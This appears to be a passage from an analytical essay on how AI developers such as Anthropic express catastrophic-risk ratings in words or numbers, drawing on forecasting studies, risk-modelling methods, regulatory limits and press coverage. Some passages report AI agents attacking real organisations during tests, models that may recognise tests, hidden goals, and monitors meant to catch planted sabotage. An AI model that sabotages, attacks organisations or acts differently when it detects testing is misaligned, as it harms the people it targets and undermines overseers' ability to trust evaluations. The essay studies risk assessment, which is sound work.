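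A similar program for AI would need people to agree on which events developers must report and to estimate the chance that each would have ended in catastrophe. Estimating that chance is far harder for AI misbehavior than for a reactor fault. When a reactor valve sticks, engineers know what other equipment would have to fail before the core melted, but nobody has a tested list of the steps between an AI agent attacking a company and a million deaths.

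### Intermediate events and records elsewhere

AI developers could also forecast intermediate events that happen often enough for the forecasts to be scored. Anthropic might forecast whether its monitors will catch 90% of planted sabotage attempts, or whether outside testers will get around a new safeguard within a month. METR asked for predictions of this sort about which long tasks Opus 4.6 would fail.

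Such forecasts can be tested with much smaller samples. If the true probability is either 10% or 30%, about 20 to 26 independent forecasts are enough, on average, to favor the right one by 20 to 1. A developer could collect that many in a year. A company that had repeatedly underestimated how often its safeguards would fail would have good reason to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk as well.

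These forecasts test only the early steps in the chain leading to catastrophe. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance of serious sabotage and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such sabotage leads to catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 in 10,000. Scored forecasts might confirm the 10%. But if the second figure were really 1 in 10, the total risk would be 1 in 100, and the developer's forecasting record would still look excellent.

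People can also judge an estimate by its author's record on other subjects. This assumes that skill carries over, and the Canadian study gives some reason to doubt that it does, even within politics. Its analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, while the best experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock explained about 20%. Tetlock's experts were also overconfident, whereas the Canadians were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggested that the Canadians did better partly because they had to defend their forecasts to skeptical managers and readers. They advised other intelligence organizations not to copy their correction before studying their own forecasts.

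The assumption is even less secure for catastrophes. Mandel and Barnes mention meteorologists and bridge players as very well-calibrated experts, and both groups find out quickly and often whether they were right. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe gets no such feedback. A good record on elections or wars is evidence of careful reasoning, and perhaps of a willingness to change one's mind, but it consists mostly of probabilities between 5% and 95%, so it is weak evidence that the forecaster can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

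### What the 2026 incidents can show

The incidents in which AI agents attacked real organizations during tests are useful evidence about intermediate events. Anthropic found three such attacks in its own records, or about 1 in 47,000 test runs if its review found them all. Any claim that such behavior would never get past the company's controls was therefore wrong.

It is much less clear whether the attacks were near misses for a catastrophe. The agents seem to have been trying to pass tests, and no one has published an estimate of the chance that any of the attacks would have led to mass deaths.

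An invented example shows how much incidents like these might reasonably change someone's estimate. A reader initially thinks a catastrophic risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and that such incidents are three times as likely if the higher figure is right. After learning of them, she should give the higher figure a probability of 75%. Her overall estimate would rise from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,300, both of which she might call "very low".

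The incidents therefore give Anthropic a reason to raise its estimate, but they can't show that its earlier rating was wrong, because Anthropic never said which probabilities "very low" excluded.

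## What a numerical estimate adds and how reliable it is

A numerical estimate is more specific than an undefined phrase, but it adds information only if the person giving it can distinguish that probability from nearby ones. If analysts can only sort events into a few rough classes, a reader learns no more from "12%" than from "unlikely" as defined on a published scale.

### Accuracy lost by rounding

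The strongest evidence for using numerical estimates comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers gave numerical probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analyzed 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

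They scored the original forecasts, rounded each one to the midpoint of a verbal class, and scored them again. Under Directive 203, for example, a forecast of 47% becomes 50%, the midpoint of "roughly even chance". They measured the loss as the percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score. The table shows this loss for the median question.

| Forecasters | Directive 203 (seven classes) | Seven equal classes | Three equal classes | Two equal classes |
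|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Three classes correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. Two classes correspond to phrases such as "we assess that", which imply only that a statement is more likely true than false.

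The best forecasters therefore lost a lot of information when their estimates were put into vague language, but little when they were put into Directive 203's terms. The study is much stronger evidence against undefined or very coarse terms than against a well-made scale. The two seven-class columns also show that the position of the boundaries matters, because superforecasters lost six times as much with equal classes as with Directive 203. Directive 203 has a narrow class at each end, while the lowest of the seven equal classes runs from 0% to 14%.

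The average losses are larger than the medians, reaching 562% for superforecasters when their forecasts are rounded into two classes. This is partly because a good forecaster's score is often close to zero. Someone who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower half, raises the score to 0.0625, which is 625 times as high but still a fairly small penalty.

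For extreme probabilities, whether a precise number is more accurate than a rounded one depends on who made the forecast. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts in the lowest of the seven equal classes, superforecasters' median score worsened by 32%. For all forecasters together, the median score improved slightly, though the average worsened. Under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved the median score for all forecasters by 7.5%, but superforecasters' score still worsened by 55%. Rounding discarded information in the superforecasters' small probabilities, but the group as a whole was overconfident often enough that rounded numbers did about as well or better.

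Friedman was more optimistic in *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, written for the Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass atrocities. He said that forecasters generally gained most from precision at very small probabilities and could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance. But 2% is far above most of the probabilities that "very low" might cover. Nearly a fifth of the forecasts in the study were exactly 0% or 100%, and the researchers changed these to 1% and 99% for the logarithmic test, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. The average forecast was also made only 76 days before its question closed.

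The skill seems to be learnable, which would give Kent's "poets" less reason to avoid numbers. Working in a team and an hour of training in probability each increased the number of classes a forecaster could usefully distinguish, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

Rounding to a midpoint also favors words, because it assumes that readers know the official range, and the experiments on printed ranges found that they often don't. Errors among very small probabilities barely affect the Brier score, so these losses are a poor measure of how much information a vague word leaves out of a rating of catastrophic risk.

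### Estimates of AI risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds, meaning limits on the risk itself, and had instead defined unacceptable danger by what a model could do. They drew on other industries to discuss two ways a company could use a risk threshold, both of which require an estimate of the risk. The company could apply the threshold directly, for example by refusing to release a model that exceeded it, or indirectly, for example to help decide where to set its capability thresholds.

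*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reported that there was still no consensus on best current practice, although the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods. The nuclear industry's approach works best when engineers can list in advance the ways a system may fail. A general-purpose AI model can fail in too many ways for that, and it sometimes hides its own errors.

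Some researchers have produced estimates anyway. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from a hypothetical test result in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. If a second kind of study also gave a significant result, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report puts the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year. If that figure refers to the increase in risk, it implies about 2 million deaths per epidemic. All the forecasts were highly uncertain.

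The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put this risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Both estimates fall under "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, although the second is five times the first.

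Nobody can yet check the 0.3% or the 1.5%, but the Forecasting Research Institute has checked some related forecasts. In 2025, a research group called Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether access to AI models helped people with laboratory work. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak, and the estimates moved closer together. This convergence is only weak evidence of greater accuracy, because people who see each other's answers tend to converge whether or not they are right.

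*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the models it studied agreed closely, with a mean estimate of 10.2% and a median of 10.0%, while human experts did not. The models may have learned the same figure from similar text, so their estimates shouldn't be counted as independent opinions.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, describes one of the most detailed methods for estimating AI risk numerically. The method has six steps, and the paper uses cyberattacks as its main example.

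The modelers first choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities, so they keep only a small set that is plausible and representative. They then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They further divide the chance of success by stage of the attack.

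In the third step, they use incident reports and historical rates to estimate each quantity for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. An outside expert then reviews the estimates. As a test, the researchers gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three.

In the fourth step, the modelers rank the tasks in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, by difficulty and pick about five levels. In the fifth step, they ask experts to suppose that a task at one of these levels is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and to estimate the chance that a criminal group using the model could, for example, develop a certain type of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and revise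 them. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an expert who learned that a model could solve a task called "Unbreakable" raised their estimate of the chance of success for one malware step by 5%.

In the last step, a computer draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution, which supports statements such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in damage this year".

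An invented example shows how uncertain a probability derived from a benchmark result can be. Suppose an attack has three stages, and the expert thinks each has a 50% chance of success, with 90% confidence that the right figure is between 30% and 70%. Her best guess for the whole attack is 12.5%. If her errors on the three stages are independent, the simulation gives a 90% interval of about 5% to 23%. Multiplying the three lower ends and the three upper ends gives 2.7% to 34%, which is more accurate if her errors tend to go in the same direction at every stage. With ten independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is 74%, and the interval of 5% to 23% becomes 40% to 93%.

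*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. In seven, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk. Nine experts provided estimates for one of the scenarios. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of the effect of AI also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they varied most for the most capable models. The researchers advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions, and published them so that other experts could identify which ones they disputed.

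The method is less suited to catastrophes than to ordinary cybercrime. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it probably underestimates total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it, and they recommend modeling such events separately. For simplicity, they also made no allowance for unmodeled routes to success. There is also less historical data on catastrophes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records, while experts on biological attacks must reason mostly about events that have never occurred.

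Even a benchmark result is uncertain. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 2 of 100 test prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The prompts also may not resemble real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calling such a result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, and notes that benchmarks are typically published without confidence intervals.

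### When the argument might be wrong

Very small estimates have a further problem, which the first section illustrated with a possibly flawed argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a report which puts a catastrophe at 1 in a billion has really estimated its probability on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. The probability that a reader needs is

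P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a developer puts a risk at 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the developer's argument contains a serious error, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it does. The reader's overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1 in 91,000, which is eleven times the developer's figure.

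If the developer's further analysis reduced the original estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, without making an error any less likely, the overall probability would fall only from 1 in 91,000 to 1 in 100,000. Correcting for possible error hardly changes larger estimates. Under the same assumptions about error, a stated risk of 10% becomes 9.9%.

Ord and colleagues give an example in which the effect is much larger. A report states a risk of 1 in a billion, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk.

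An error rate below 1 in 1,000 would be surprising for a new kind of report about a new kind of system. Errors can enter through the underlying theory, the model built from it, or the calculations. Ord and colleagues looked at retracted scientific papers. One analysis estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where staff have every reason to be careful, about 1% to 2% of the drug doses given were wrong. In a random sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. None of these figures measures the error rate in AI risk reports.

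Critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. If someone put the chance of a flaw in his reasoning at only 1 in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw at another 1 in a million, her estimate would be 1 in a trillion. That is still reassuring, but it is 10^28 times his upper limit.

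Ord and colleagues argue that when a stated probability is already tiny, almost any allowance for error will raise it, even though the true risk could also be lower than stated.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no one could ever establish that a risk is very small. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two arguments each support an estimate of 1 in a million, and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Assuming that one sound argument is enough to establish the estimate, and that the risk is still 1 in 1,000 if both are flawed, the second argument lowers the overall probability from 1 in 91,000 to about 1 in 910,000. But the arguments have to be independent, and two behavioral tests of the same model may not be.

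The hardest figure to estimate is the risk if the argument fails. If that risk were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000 in the first example, the overall probability would be about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 91,000. This is a strong case against tiny point estimates, but it isn't a reason to prefer verbal ratings, because "very low" depends on the same argument, which is just as likely to be wrong. With a numerical estimate, a reader can at least adjust for the chance that the argument fails.

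### How the question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute found that estimates of tiny risks can depend greatly on how the question is asked. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, participants saw examples of low-probability events and answered in odds instead of percentages. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

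A change of mind can't plausibly explain this difference. Asking for percentages may have led people to give whole numbers, in which case the first survey overstated their beliefs. Or the examples may have lowered the second set of answers by showing people what a small probability looks like. Because the format and the examples changed together, it isn't clear how much each contributed, or which set of answers was closer to what people believed.

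It is also unclear how much this affects specialists. In the institute's forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Someone replied that this did not establish how much less. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate by only three orders of magnitude, it would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

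A developer that asks its staff for numbers should therefore ask in more than one format, without examples that suggest an answer. If the staff say 1% in one format and 1 in 100,000 in another, the discrepancy is worth reporting, and the published range should cover both. An organization that uses only a verbal scale won't see this discrepancy, but its staff's beliefs may be just as inconsistent.

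### False precision

An old objection to numerical estimates is that they imply knowledge nobody has. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who asked in a textbook on intelligence what the difference is between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". John Maynard Keynes wrote that for some questions there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability.

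The tournament partly supports Lowenthal. On the average question, about six equal classes, each about 16 percentage points wide, were enough to avoid any detectable loss of accuracy, so a 10-point difference often meant little. But the average superforecaster could use about eleven classes, each 9 points wide, so the difference between their forecasts of 60% and 70% was usually real. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the Early Warning Project that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that words and coarse scales reduced accuracy in geopolitical forecasting.

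This reply doesn't extend to AI catastrophes, where no one has shown a comparable skill. Models can also turn rough guesses into precise-looking results. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyzes agreements to restrain AI development, using scenario figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These include a 75% probability of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed and about 40% if assessors and governments cap each company's risk. The paper labels these figures as judgments, not estimates. Yet its model implies an "initial diffusion share" of 81.49%. Quoting that figure without the label would overstate how much is known.

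A better response to false precision is to give less precise numbers. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes interval probabilities, in which an evaluator who is unsure of a 40% estimate might say "between 25% and 50%". For small risks, the interval can span orders of magnitude. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that places the likelihood of harm in bands this wide and combines it with levels of severity. Anthropic could not reach a consensus on a precise estimate in 2025, but it could still have published a range that included the estimates of everyone involved.

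When a risk estimate is a range, someone still has to decide which part of it to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that using the upper end errs on the side of caution, while using the lower end avoids unnecessary regulation. If a developer publishes only "low" rather than the range, it may already have made this choice for others without letting them see it.

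*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers commonly have to extract imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments. When doing nothing is also a choice, they cannot avoid using such material. This seems to answer critics who would reject any number where no frequencies exist. It supports using rough numbers, but it doesn't show that they are reliable.

Stating confidence separately from probability also helps, because readers can confuse the two. Friedman and colleagues cite the US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, in which the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin aimed to help Donald Trump, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". A reader could not tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less likely than the other agencies did, or thought it equally likely but had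 weaker evidence.

### The rating rewritten

The following example shows how a developer could rewrite "very low but not negligible". The model and numbers are fictional and do not represent Anthropic's views.

> The risk is very low. We estimate a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 that sabotage by model X, as we use it during 2027, will cause at least a million deaths before 2037 that would not have happened without the model. We have low confidence in this range because it depends heavily on tests that the model may have recognized as tests. We would raise the upper end to 1 in 100 if our monitors missed more than a tenth of planted sabotage attempts. We would lower the upper end to 1 in 10,000 if a second method, such as examining the model's internal workings, independently found no sign of hidden goals.

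The lower end of the range corresponds to "not negligible", and the upper end is the highest risk that counts as "very low". The range also allows for mistakes in the argument. Suppose the developer thinks the risk is 1 in 100,000 if its argument is sound. If there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 50,000. If those figures are 5% and 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000. Both results fall inside the range.

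An outside reviewer might accept the second set of assumptions but put the chance of a flaw at 20%. Her estimate would then be about 1 in 500, twice the upper end of the published range, so she could not simply mark the rating "agree".

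## Effects of the wording on decisions, trust and accountability

Anthropic uses its ratings to justify continuing its work. Its February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk as "low" for each of its four priority threats. "With this in mind", Anthropic judged that its AI development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test compares costs with benefits, so a rating of "low" risk can't settle it alone.

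Anthropic listed three kinds of benefits: especially useful applications of AI, safety practices that other developers could copy, and information for policymakers and the public. Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and software for working with scientific literature, which over 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. Anthropic did not estimate the total value of these benefits, and wrote that the section on benefits might have to carry more weight if risks rose.

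### The numbers a cost-benefit test needs

Testing whether the benefits of a company's work justify the risk of catastrophe requires the probability of a catastrophe and measures of the harm and the benefits in the same units. Dividing the benefits by the harm gives the highest probability at which the work is still worthwhile. If the work saved 10,000 lives a year and a catastrophe would kill a billion people, that probability would be 1 in 100,000 a year. "Very low" could describe a risk of 1 in a million, which would pass the test easily, or a risk of 1 in 1,000, which would fail it by a factor of a hundred.

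Some of the claimed benefits are themselves reductions in risk, which makes them easier to compare with the risk Anthropic adds. Suppose the whole industry has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade, and other developers' use of Anthropic's safety methods lowers this to 4.9%. Anthropic's own models could then add a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 before the company did more harm than good by this measure.

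But Anthropic may also speed up its competitors, which could cancel the benefit. It said others could train their models on its models' outputs, learn its methods, or attract more investment because it had shown that AI makes money. In the example, if this raised the industry's risk from 4.9% back to 5%, there would be no benefit to offset the risk from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic wrote that it wasn't obvious whether faster progress raises or lowers risk overall, and called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk. It repeated the caveat in its final risk-benefit section but left it out of the same judgement in the executive summary, which more people probably read.

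Anthropic counted only the benefits it adds beyond those of the industry as a whole. The comparable risk is the risk Anthropic adds, including any from accelerating others in the industry, but the four ratings may not describe this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also found Anthropic's argument for its rating on automated research inadequate, though it accepted the rating.

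Anthropic wrote in a footnote that, when choosing which threats to prioritize, it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. It did not publish any such estimates alongside the cost-benefit judgement.

### What a rating changes under Anthropic's policy

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 dropped this commitment. The company argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, agreed that this was a real problem. They also noted that the older policy always had an escape clause, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

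The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires each risk report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Stricter rules apply if Anthropic both judges that systems like its own impose a "high" absolute risk across the industry and justifies continuing partly by arguing that others would pose much of the risk anyway. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, analyze the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

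If the argument about marginal risk plays "a major role", Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can approve it themselves. Since Anthropic has not defined "high", the people who choose the word strongly influence which procedure applies.

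The change from "very low" to "low" in August did not trigger any of these steps. Anthropic's firmest commitments to delay a model apply, regardless of the risk rating, when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and either Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. In other cases, the company may pause and has promised to "strongly consider" doing so.

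Williams and Freund worried that a report which called the risk unacceptable but still defended deployment would cause less alarm than a broken promise to pause. They also objected that Anthropic largely grades itself. But they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep, and valued the new reports for their transparency. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the reports "quantify risk", though the overall ratings in February were all given in words.

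### Limits on tolerable risk in other fields

Some regulators publish the probabilities at which a risk becomes intolerable or too small to worry about. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It would tolerate an annual chance of death of up to roughly 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has a risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

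The 1986 safety goals of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, state that nuclear plants should impose "no significant additional risk" on individuals. The commission then defined this numerically. The risk of prompt death to people near a plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. At American death rates of the time, these limits were about 1 in 2 million a year for accidents and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer.

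Lawyers call a risk too small to regulate *de minimis*. For traces of animal drugs in food, the US Food and Drug Administration sets this limit at a 1 in a million chance of cancer over a lifetime. People may reject such a limit even when a regulator defines it exactly. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy on radiation doses "below regulatory concern". It met strong public opposition, and Congress revoked it in 1992.

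| Approach | What "not negligible" would mean for one person | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | Above 1 in a million a year | A duty to keep reducing the risk, or to stop if it is intolerable |
| US nuclear safety goals | Above 0.1% of the comparable background risk | The plant falls short of the goal |
| *De minimis* limit for animal drugs | Above 1 in a million over a lifetime | The regulator cannot dismiss the risk as trivial |

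In Britain, a company that called a risk "very low but not negligible" in the HSE's sense would therefore have to add further safeguards or show that they cost far too much for the risk they removed. Anthropic's use of the phrase creates no such duty, although the company does plan further safeguards.

These limits don't carry over directly to a global catastrophe. If an event would kill everyone, each person's annual chance of dying in it equals the event's annual probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction each year would just meet the HSE's limit for members of the public, yet it adds up to about 1% over a century. If the same individual risk came from unrelated accidents, about 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people would die each year and humanity would continue. Both cases have the same expected number of deaths in the first year, and both would meet a limit based only on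 individual risk.

The HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. One way to extend this limit is to lower the allowed probability in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit would then be 1 in 100 million a year for a million deaths and 1 in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths. Nobody could show that an AI developer met either limit, and the HSE designed its criterion for industrial sites, not for global catastrophes. A rule that gave extra weight to very large accidents would set even lower limits.

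The nuclear goals have a different problem, which is that they protect people who live near a plant, while a global catastrophe could affect people everywhere. Most of those people would have had no say in whether to take the risk. The HSE sets a limit ten times stricter for risks imposed on the public than for risks to workers, and an AI developer's rating covers risks to people who have never used its products.

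The HSE's approach of setting an upper limit, a negligible level and a duty to reduce risks between the two could still be useful. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of causing a million deaths. A safeguard that halved this chance would save 50 expected lives a year. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the safeguard is worth £100 million a year, and under the HSE's rule the developer could justify refusing it only if it cost well above that. If the annual chance were 1 in a million, the same safeguard would be worth £1 million a year. A developer that knows only that its risk is "very low" cannot do this calculation.

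### Experiments on choices

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions that described the chances in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information first. This counts against the fear that officials will treat a numerical estimate as more certain than it is and rush into action.

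The same research also found that participants who had to assess probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they gave numbers, especially those who were least accurate. The researchers thought training might correct this. Numbers may therefore help the officials who read a risk report but make some of its writers overconfident, which is a good reason to have outsiders challenge the estimates before publication.

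*Words or Numbers? How Framing Uncertainties Affects Risk Assessment and Decision-Making* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) reports a more abstract experiment with 200 people in the UK. Each participant drew lottery tickets that paid £2 if they won. The chance of winning was shown either as a percentage or as one of the IPCC's phrases. Before learning the result, participants named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A computer then made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was above that price, so participants could not gain by misstating their price.

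People valued some tickets less when they saw the odds in words rather than numbers. Even among participants who understood the phrase roughly as intended, those who read "likely" asked for about 23 pence less than those who read "75%". For "about as likely as not" and "50%", the difference was about 14 pence. Readers who guess the right number for "likely" still don't know that they are right, and Bodenberger and Thommes attributed the lower valuations to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones.

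The result for a 1% chance, the most relevant to catastrophes, was quite different. The ticket was worth 2 pence on average, but people who read "1%" asked for about 75 pence and people who read "exceptionally unlikely" asked for about 76, both more than 35 times its worth. Numbers alone apparently do not stop people from giving too much weight to a small probability. After adjustment, words lowered the asking price by an estimated 3 pence, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of about 25 pence to an increase of about 18, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. People with better numerical skills overvalued the ticket much less.

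The two studies also found effects in different directions. Words made the lottery tickets less attractive, while numbers made risky actions less attractive to the security professionals. One difference is that the tickets offered only gains, and Bodenberger and Thommes cite earlier work suggesting that ambiguity aversion may hold only for gains at moderate or high probabilities. An AI catastrophe is a very unlikely loss. Neither study shows that replacing "very low" with a number would make a regulator stricter or more lenient.

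### Experiments on trust and blame

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, as many experts fear. The 5,780 participants, who included readers of the BBC News website, read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, some with a numerical range and others with a verbal statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

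A developer that publishes a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 may therefore lose less trust than it expects. The evidence is indirect, because these experiments concerned uncertainty about existing facts, and none of their ranges covered the chance of a disaster. Readers might also take a hundredfold range as an admission that the company knows very little.

A speaker's credibility is more at risk when something they called "unlikely" happens. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2019), Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and R. Murray Lark told people that an event had occurred after it was predicted to be unlikely. People thought less of the person who made the prediction, even though it was not necessarily wrong. Speakers lost the least credibility when the prediction was numerical, either a single figure or a range. They lost more when they combined the number with the word "unlikely" than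 when they used the number alone.

Jenkins and Harris later found that the direction of a phrase matters too. A speaker who had said there was "a chance" of the event kept more credibility than one who had called it "unlikely". "Not negligible" might protect Anthropic in the same way after an accident, while "very low" would make the company look worse. Nobody seems to have tested a phrase that combines the two directions.

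A company's credibility would matter little if the catastrophe occurred, so the findings are more relevant to the smaller claims that support a rating, such as Anthropic's statement in August that its models were "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. If evidence of such capabilities turned up, people would probably judge the company more harshly for having said "unlikely" than for having said "10%".

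### How the press reported the ratings

News coverage in February treated the rating as both a warning and a reassurance. Anthropic had just rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quoted the phrase exactly, but its headline would have given many readers the opposite impression.

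Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) left out the word "very" and reported that Anthropic considered the risk "low, but not negligible". Its headline also referred to a different danger, based on a finding that the model had sometimes given small amounts of help to people who wanted to misuse it. The rating concerned harmful actions by the model itself, as Axios explained further down. A reader who combined the headline with the rating would think Anthropic had called the risk of criminal misuse low, which it had not done in its report.

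Axios left out the word "very" when it reported the rating in February, and the omission mattered more in August, when the rating had risen from "very low" to "low". Anyone who remembered the February version would have seen "low" both times and concluded that nothing had changed. Axios did report the August change correctly, with "AI risks rising" in the headline and a statement near the top that the risks were still low. Both descriptions were accurate, but without a number to compare with the last one, a writer can easily make the same rating sound alarming or comforting.

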